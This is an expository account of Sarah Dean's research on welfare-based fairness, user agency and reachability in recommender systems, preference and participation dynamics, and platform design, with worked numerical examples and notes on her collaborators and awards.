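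### Fairness as a statement about welfare

For a bank that can predict how loans affect people, Liu and colleagues proposed a more direct option than a fairness constraint. The bank would maximize the average gain of group A while giving up no more than a fixed amount of profit. In the invented population, group A gains most when the bank lends to 40 percent of it. The bank would then break even on the group, because the losses on the second 20 percent cancel the profits on the first. If the bank were willing to give up half of that profit, it would lend to 30 percent.

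*Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020), by Esther Rolf, Max Simchowitz, Dean and four others, developed this idea without dividing people into groups. Each person has a profit score $p$, the institution's expected gain from approving them, and a welfare score $w$, the expected improvement in their wellbeing. The institution approves a person when

$$(1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,w \ge 0,$$

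where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much welfare counts. If the scores are exact, no other policy does better on both objectives at once. As $\alpha$ rises, each further unit of profit that the institution gives up buys less welfare.

Dean showed that a group fairness constraint is a special case of this rule. If the constraint leads the bank to approve people in group $j$ whose profit score is at least $t_j$, it acts as if everyone in that group had the welfare score

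$$w_j = -\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,t_j.$$

In the invented population, demographic parity makes the bank lend to applicants in group A on whom it expects to lose 3 units. With $\alpha = 1/2$, this means treating every loan to group A as if it did 3 units of good, including loans that lower the borrower's score by 105 points on average. A supporter of demographic parity could answer that the approval rate matters in itself, or that a credit score is a poor measure of what a loan does for someone. Both answers are arguments about welfare, and Dean wanted people to have such arguments openly.

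In practice, an institution has to predict both scores. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* shows that the resulting loss is at most a weighted sum of the errors in the two predictions. Deciding what counts as welfare is harder, and the method leaves that to others. Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Machine Learning Should Maximize Welfare, Not (Only) Accuracy*, have since argued that machine learning as a whole lacks a proper notion of social welfare and should take one from economics.

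An early version of the 2020 paper is also the most likely winner of the prize associated with Dean at the 2019 NeurIPS workshop AI for Social Good. This is an inference from the paper's subject and date.

### What a user can reach

Dean had come to recommender systems through the company Canopy, and the last chapter of her thesis is about how much control these systems leave to their users. Most studies either look at one round of recommendations or simulate how users will behave. Dean asked what outcomes users could achieve if they tried, which doesn't require predicting their behavior.

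*Recommendations and User Agency* (2019) defined the problem for systems that always show the items with the highest predicted ratings. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, extended it to systems that choose partly at random. They defined the reachability of item $i$ for user $u$ as

$$R(u,i) = \max_{a}\ \Pr(\text{the system recommends } i \text{ to } u \text{ after } u \text{ takes action } a).$$

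An action here means changing some old ratings or rating some new items. If $R$ is low, the user is unlikely to see the item whichever of these actions they take, so the cause is the system rather than the user's habits.

The calculation is manageable for many common recommenders, because each item's score $s_i$ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the ratings that the user can change. The system then recommends item $i$ with probability

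$$\frac{e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s_j}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means less randomness. The logarithm of this probability is a concave function of the ratings, so a computer can find the maximum without getting stuck at a lower peak.

Suppose a listener can change only one rating, $a$, between 1 and 5. A jazz track has the score $a$, a rock track $5-a$, and a folk track always 2.4. With $\beta = 1$, the listener can raise the chance of jazz to 93 percent by choosing $a = 5$, but can raise the chance of folk to at most 31 percent, by choosing $a = 2.5$. With $\beta = 10$, jazz can reach almost 100 percent, but folk only 16 percent. If the system always picks the top score, folk is unreachable, because jazz or rock always scores at least 2.5. Randomness therefore lets users reach items they otherwise could not, but gives them less control over the rest.

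### Auditing real data

Dean audited recommenders trained on three public datasets: about a million movie ratings from MovieLens, a sample of listening records from LastFM covering 20,109 artists, and clicks on 247 categories of Microsoft news. One type of model used matrix factorization, which describes each user and item by a short list of numbers and predicts ratings from how well the two lists match. The other, a neighborhood model tested only on movies, predicts a rating from the user's ratings of similar items. For movies, she computed reachability for 176 users and 500 random films per user in each setting, with 5, 10 or 20 ratings open to change.

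More randomness raised average reachability. When there was less, a small number of films had a high chance of being recommended. Users also had more influence when they could change more ratings.

Dean then checked whether the systems favored items with high average ratings. She measured each item's availability, meaning its average probability of being recommended across users, first at baseline and then with each user acting to make that recommendation as likely as possible. The table gives the rank correlation between availability and average rating when users could rate the next ten items recommended to them, with $\beta = 2$. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical.

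| Data | Model | As things stood | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | Matrix factorization | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Movies | Neighborhood | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| News | Matrix factorization | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Music | Matrix factorization | 0.67 | 0.15 |

(Elsewhere in the thesis, the figures in the first row are 0.87 and 0.57.) Users could undo much of the bias with matrix factorization but not with the neighborhood model, where Dean concluded that it would persist regardless of what users did. Her further results narrow that conclusion, since the correlation mostly disappeared when users could edit ten random ratings from their history. The next ten recommendations resemble one another, so rating them gives a user little influence over anything else. The barrier comes from the interface as much as the model, and a company could lower it by inviting users to revise old ratings.

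It is also debatable whether the correlation counts as a bias, because Dean defined "popular" items as those with high average ratings, and a good recommender should presumably show well-liked films more often. When she measured popularity by the number of ratings instead, she found no clear pattern. She also found no trend by the gender of users or artists.

### Accuracy and reachability together

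Dean proved that, at least for matrix factorization, a company can make more items reachable without accepting worse predictions. In these models, each item is a point in space, and an item that lies between others is hard to reach because its score is an average of theirs.

Suppose three items are at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, and an item's score is its position times the user's. For a user at 0.5, the scores are −0.5, 0 and 0.5. Wherever the user is, the middle item can never score higher than both of the others. To fix this, Dean adds a dimension and moves the items to $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, so that all are equally far from the center and none lies between the others. The user moves to $(0.5, 0)$, and the three scores stay the same. But if new ratings take the user to $(0,1)$, the scores become 0, 1 and 0, and the middle item ranks first. The same construction works for any number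 of distinct items in any number of dimensions.

The proof assumes that users can change enough ratings of sufficiently different items and can give any number as a rating. If ratings are limited to a scale from 1 to 5, some items may stay out of reach. The proof shows only that the predictions made before the user acts are preserved, not that later predictions would be accurate. Dean also acknowledged that, in practice, people may never use the control they have.

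### Do offline tests predict live performance?

Developers usually judge a recommender offline, by how well it predicts ratings that users have already given. A live system also affects which ratings it receives next, so the model that scores best offline might not serve users best. Companies rarely let researchers experiment on their users, so Krauth, Dean and colleagues used six simulated environments to compare eleven recommenders in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020).

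Models with better offline results tended to do better online too, which gives some support to the usual practice of comparing models offline. But further offline improvements brought diminishing gains online, and the ranking of the recommenders changed with how much data they started with. A small offline lead is therefore weak evidence for choosing one model over another. The simulated users followed rules that the researchers wrote, so the relationship could be stronger or weaker on a real platform.

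*Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) reports a large live experiment on the shopping site OTTO. The most reliable offline measure depended on what the company wanted to increase. One measure predicted how often customers bought an item after clicking on it, but multiplying it by a standard accuracy measure better predicted the number of units sold.

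## Research since the doctorate, the Cornell group and its funding

In her thesis, Dean studied which items users could get a recommender system to recommend by changing their ratings. In most of her later work on recommendation, the system affects its users, so their tastes shift with what they consume or they leave for another service.

### When recommendations change tastes

Her 2022 paper with Morgenstern is about preference dynamics, or how a user's tastes change in response to what a system recommends. Dean and Morgenstern represent the user and each item as arrows of length 1, whose coordinates stand for attributes such as genre. The user's affinity for an item is the inner product $p_t^\top q_t$, which runs from −1 (complete dislike) to 1. After the user consumes item $q_t$, the taste $p_t$ changes to

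$$\tilde p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta_t\,(p_t^\top q_t)\,q_t, \qquad p_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde p_{t+1}}{\|\tilde p_{t+1}\|},$$

where $\eta_t$ is how impressionable the user is, and the division brings the arrow back to length 1. An item the user likes pulls the taste toward it, and an item the user dislikes pushes the taste away. Psychologists call this pattern biased assimilation.

Suppose a listener's taste is (0.6, 0.8), with jazz as the first coordinate and folk as the second, and the app plays a pure jazz track at (1, 0). The affinity is 0.6. With $\eta = 0.5$, the update adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the jazz coordinate, which gives (0.9, 0.8), or about (0.75, 0.66) after rescaling. Each play divides the ratio of folk to jazz by 1.5, so after five plays the affinity is 0.98. The taste for folk eventually disappears. A listener who started at (−0.6, 0.8) would move the other way and end up disliking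 jazz completely.

In this model, an app can earn high ratings with almost no skill, just by finding one item the listener mildly likes and playing it repeatedly. In the example, the total shortfall from perfect affinity is about 0.92, however long the app runs. High ratings are therefore weak evidence that an app has discovered someone's taste, because it may have created it.

Dean and Morgenstern took the update rule from models of public opinion in which everybody sees the same content and the population splits into two opposed camps. Under personalized recommendation, users who start near the same item instead converge on it and lose the differences between them, an effect Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse".

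They propose that a recommender should aim to keep a user's tastes unchanged, and they measure success by $p_t^\top p_0$, the match between the user's present and original tastes. Always recommending the item closest to the user's taste fails by this measure unless the item matches exactly, since the taste drifts to the item and stays there. They instead choose items at random, with probabilities that make the items' effects on the user's taste cancel out.

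For example, a user at (1, 0) might receive items at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) with equal probability. On average, each update multiplies the user's first coordinate by $1 + 0.64\eta$ and the second by $1 + 0.36\eta$. If the user's taste shifts slightly by chance, the first coordinate grows faster than the second, and the taste returns to (1, 0). But with items at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), the two factors swap and any small deviation grows. The method therefore needs a catalog with items fairly close to the user's taste. The proof of convergence also requires that users become less impressionable over time, since otherwise each item keeps shifting the taste. The method also requires knowing the user's original taste, and the recommendations made to learn that taste also change it.

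### Is the model right about people?

Dean and Morgenstern assumed the update rule and did not fit it to anyone's behavior. Other researchers have varied the assumptions more than they have tested them. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), Curmei and her co-authors built alternatives from psychological effects, including mere exposure, in which people come to like what they see often. They criticized as implausible an earlier model in which interest in one kind of content grows without limit. Dean and Morgenstern's rescaling rules out unlimited growth, but it still allows a listener to end up caring only about jazz, which is not very plausible either. Curmei and her co-authors did not carry out the last step of their method, which is to compare each model's predictions with data from a working recommender.

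*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) is a theoretical study of a recommender that keeps learning while wrongly assuming that tastes are fixed. Under some conditions, it still learned what the population liked. Recommenders that experimented less and relied more on their current estimates could polarize users. For evidence from real users, the paper cites a 2014 study by Nguyen and colleagues, who observed that a film recommender recommended a narrower range of films to its users over time. That fits the theory, but the users' tastes may not have changed.

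### When users choose between services

Badly served users may also leave. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) illustrates this with a platform that has 495 users in one group and 505 in another. In each round, the platform finds something to recommend to 40 percent of the smaller group and 50 percent of the larger one. Everyone else leaves, and newcomers join each group in proportion to its current share. On average, the smaller group falls to 470 after one round and to about 260 after ten, although nobody intended to exclude anyone.

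This is an example of participation dynamics, a model of how people join, leave or switch services based on how well the services work for them. The outcome can be better when there are several services. Dean and colleagues analyzed that case in the paper on competing services she began with the Washington group, published at the machine learning conference AISTATS in 2024. In their model, each group of users gradually moves toward the services that make the smallest errors for it, and each service retrains on its current users.

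Suppose three groups of equal size have ideal service settings of 0, 2 and 5, and a service's error for a group is the squared distance from that group's ideal. Two services that each serve half of every group will both settle at the average, 7/3, with a mean error of about 4.2. This arrangement is unstable because if one service drifts slightly lower, the groups at 0 and 2 begin to prefer it, and their data move it lower still. The other service moves toward the group at 5. The services end up at 1 and 5, with a mean error of 0.67.

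In the general proof, the mean error over the whole population never rises, because it falls when users move to a service that works better for them and when a service refits its model to its current users. Dean and colleagues proved that in a stable outcome each group uses a single service, except in fragile cases where several services are ideal for the same group.

Only the average error improves, and in the example the error for the middle group rises from 0.11 to 1. The services could also have settled at 0 and 3.5, with the groups at 2 and 5 sharing a service. That outcome is also stable, but its mean error is higher, at 1.5. Finding the best division is as hard as a standard clustering problem with no known fast general method, so simple retraining cannot be expected to find it. Dean later worked with Avinandan Bose, Fazel and others on how to choose the services' starting points.

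In simulations with 50 groups, the mean error fell as the researchers added services, though some groups were worse off. Another simulation used California census data from 2018 to predict the commuting times of six racial groups, the smallest with 1.2 percent of the population. The groups again divided themselves among three services. The data determined how well a model could serve each group, but the researchers chose the rule for how people switched services. Dean and colleagues leave open whether specialization is desirable, since the gain in accuracy may come with segregation.

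### Why a greedy platform can fail

A video platform also depends on the people who make the videos. Kiyohara, Yao and Dean (2025), in *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*, modeled groups of viewers who stay if they are satisfied and groups of creators who stay if they get an audience. The satisfaction that viewers in group $k$ get from creators in group $l$ is

$$q_{k,l} = b_{k,l} + f_{k,l}(\lambda_l),$$

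where $b_{k,l}$ is how well the subject suits them and $\lambda_l$ is the number of creators. The function $f_{k,l}$ rises with $\lambda_l$ because the platform can pick better videos from a larger pool.

A greedy policy shows viewers whatever satisfies them most at the moment. Suppose a platform has 100 viewers, and sports videos always score 5 while craft videos score 4 plus 0.04 for each craft creator. With the initial 10 craft creators, craft videos score 4.4. The greedy policy shows only sports, the craft creators leave, and satisfaction stays at 5. If the platform showed everyone craft videos, and creators joined until there was one for each viewer, the score would reach 5 at 25 creators and 8 at 100.

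The greedy policy goes wrong here because only craft videos improve with more creators. If sports videos improved at the same rate, they would reach 9, and the greedy choice would be correct. Kiyohara and colleagues proved more generally that when all relationships are linear and every creator group improves at the same rate, the greedy policy does better than any mixture of greedy and random recommendation.

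Otherwise, they suggest a "look-ahead" policy. The platform estimates how many viewers and creators each possible policy would attract and picks the one that would lead to the most satisfaction. In a simulation with 20 groups on each side, the greedy policy drove creators away and eventually did worse than choosing at random, while the look-ahead policy did best. The simulation favored the look-ahead policy because the researchers gave that policy the true equations for how the populations respond.

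They then made the policy learn those equations, using tastes estimated from KuaiRec, a dataset of 1,411 viewers and 3,326 videos. This time the greedy policy beat random choice and did about as well as the look-ahead policy. A blend that gave the look-ahead policy a weight of 60 percent did best. The case for ignoring immediate satisfaction is therefore weaker when the tastes come from real viewers, although the rules for joining and leaving were still invented.

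In a 2023 paper with Jiri Hron and others, Dean studied creators who choose what to make in order to get attention. Kiyohara and colleagues summarize the paper as finding that more random recommendation can discourage high-quality niche content when the number of people on the platform is fixed. In their own model, spreading attention more widely helps because the platform can grow.

### Learning about a hidden state

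In these models, the most important quantity, such as a user's taste or patience, is usually hidden. Choi, Sattar and colleagues (2025), in *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics*, studied a system whose reward depends on both the current action and a hidden state that earlier actions have changed. Their algorithm first acts at random and estimates how much an action taken 1, 2, 3 or more steps ago affects the present reward. Those estimates are enough to plan the remaining actions, even if the state itself cannot be recovered. Over $T$ steps, $H$ steps of exploration add about $H$ to the regret, and the remaining estimation error adds about $T/\sqrt H$. The best choice, $H \approx T^{2/3}$, gives a regret of about $T^{2/3}$, the rate Dean and her co-authors had reached in 2018 for LQR. Regret here is measured against the best sequence of actions fixed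 in advance, which is an easier standard than a controller that reacts to what it observes. Finding even that sequence exactly is computationally intractable, so the researchers use an approximation. In related work from 2025, Dean studied how to identify another class of partly observed systems from limited data, and whether language models can predict sequences generated by a hidden process.

### Collaborators

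Maryam Fazel of the University of Washington is among Dean's most frequent collaborators. She co-wrote both papers about competing services, the one on hidden states, and another 2025 paper on partly observed systems. Yahya Sattar of Cornell co-wrote four papers with Dean in 2024 and 2025, mostly on learning from data how a system behaves.

Haruka Kiyohara, the first author of the paper on two-sided platforms, is also at Cornell and holds a Funai Overseas Scholarship, a Japanese award for graduate study abroad. She and her co-authors thank Thorsten Joachims, a Cornell computer scientist known for work on ranking, for early discussions. A gift from LinkedIn to Cornell and two National Science Foundation (NSF) grants helped fund the research. Dean's other Cornell co-authors include Sunmook Choi and Evan Dong. The author lists do not show who her doctoral students and postdocs are.

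Her ML Anthology page, *Dean, Sarah*, also lists a 2023 paper with Raunak Kumar and Robert Kleinberg on decisions whose losses depend on all earlier decisions. In 2024, she and Amelia Kovacs, Jerry Chee and Kimia Kazemian presented datasets for studying how recommenders handle sensitive topics, a step toward the data that her models of users lack.

### Two awards

Dean became an Early Career Fellow of AI2050 in 2024, according to Schmidt Sciences' profile *Sarah Dean*. The fellowship supports a project that combines control theory with causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. If heavy users of an app hold extreme views, for example, the app may have changed their views, or people with such views may use it more. Dean plans to build tools to anticipate harmful effects, detect them and intervene. The program classes the project under "assurance", which Schmidt Sciences'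 *Sarah Dean 2024 Early Career Fellow* describes as solving shortcomings that "may cause harm or erode public trust of AI systems". Neither version of the profile gives the size of the award.

In January 2026, Cornell announced that Dean had received a CAREER award, the NSF's grant for early-career faculty, under the number IIS-2442137. FindGrants, a commercial grant-search site, reproduces an abstract that matches Cornell's announcement. The research has three parts:

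- *Decisions based on predictions.* Dean will design algorithms that benefit from accurate predictions but still guarantee safety when the predictions are wrong.
- *Long-term effects.* She will develop ways to learn how decisions affect people when their behavior changes over time and is only partly visible.
- *Learning while acting.* She will work on reinforcement learning that needs less data and can cope with hidden states.

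The planned applications include weather prediction, aerial navigation, recommendation and robots that work with people. The grant also funds teaching material that introduces high school students to forecasting, balloon control and robotics. FindGrants lists "Up to $101K" and a date of March 31, 2030, probably the grant's end date. CAREER grants normally total at least $400,000 over five years, so the listed amount is more likely a first installment than the full sum.

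### Her public position on AI harms

Dean's public statements about AI harms mostly concern systems already in use. In the AI2050 project statement, she writes cautiously that recommenders and chatbots "have been implicated in" addiction and radicalization, and that studying such claims means working with messy data. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that recommenders can lead to clickbait, addiction and growing radicalization. The journal TMLR published this position paper in 2025. Its authors are listed alphabetically, so Dean's being first does not mean that she led the work.

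They argue that designers should write down a "formal interaction model", a set of equations for how an AI system changes its users and how the users change the system. One of their examples is a viewer whose attention span is $x_t$ and who watches videos of quality $y_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + y_t, \qquad \text{watch time} = x_t\,y_t.$$

If quality stays at 1, the attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If the platform then cuts quality to 0.5, watch time first drops to 1, then to 0.75, and eventually to 0.5. A company that measured only the immediate effect would conclude that it had lost half its watch time, when the eventual loss is three quarters.

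Dean and her co-authors describe four uses for such models: building better simulators, monitoring real systems, anticipating harm and controlling it. They surveyed the research on recommenders and found that most of it was about anticipating and controlling effects, and much less was about specifying interactions well enough to implement them or monitoring them in practice. This criticism applies to a good deal of Dean's own work, including the preference model with Morgenstern. Dean and her co-authors also want designers and auditors to use formal models for language models, hiring systems and autonomous cars. Dean's clearest position on regulation is still the one in her 2022 white paper with Gilbert, which proposed reports that regulators could read.

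In the 2026 article, De Pasquale and colleagues treat the recommender as a controller and argue that fairness to users and creators can improve a platform's performance over time. Their simplest example gives each user an opinion $x_t$ between 0 and 1, which moves toward the recommended content $r_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,x_t + \alpha\,r_t.$$

A platform that maximizes engagement shows content at 1 to everyone whose opinion is above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else, so small initial differences grow until opinions reach the extremes. De Pasquale and colleagues propose mixing in random content. If a fifth of recommendations are random, the average content shown to a user above 0.5 is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and opinions on that side settle around 0.9 instead of 1. Most of the polarization remains unless the random content moves users across the middle.

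More randomness also reduced engagement in their simulations, which seems to contradict the claim that fairness helps performance. The claim depends on effects that this example leaves out, such as creators who quit when nobody sees their work. De Pasquale and colleagues recommend a more selective method, in which the platform ranks items by relevance but guarantees each viewpoint minimum exposure. The platform can then choose unfamiliar content that still suits the user in other ways. They also acknowledge that people sometimes engage with content because it offends them, which their engagement equation does not capture.
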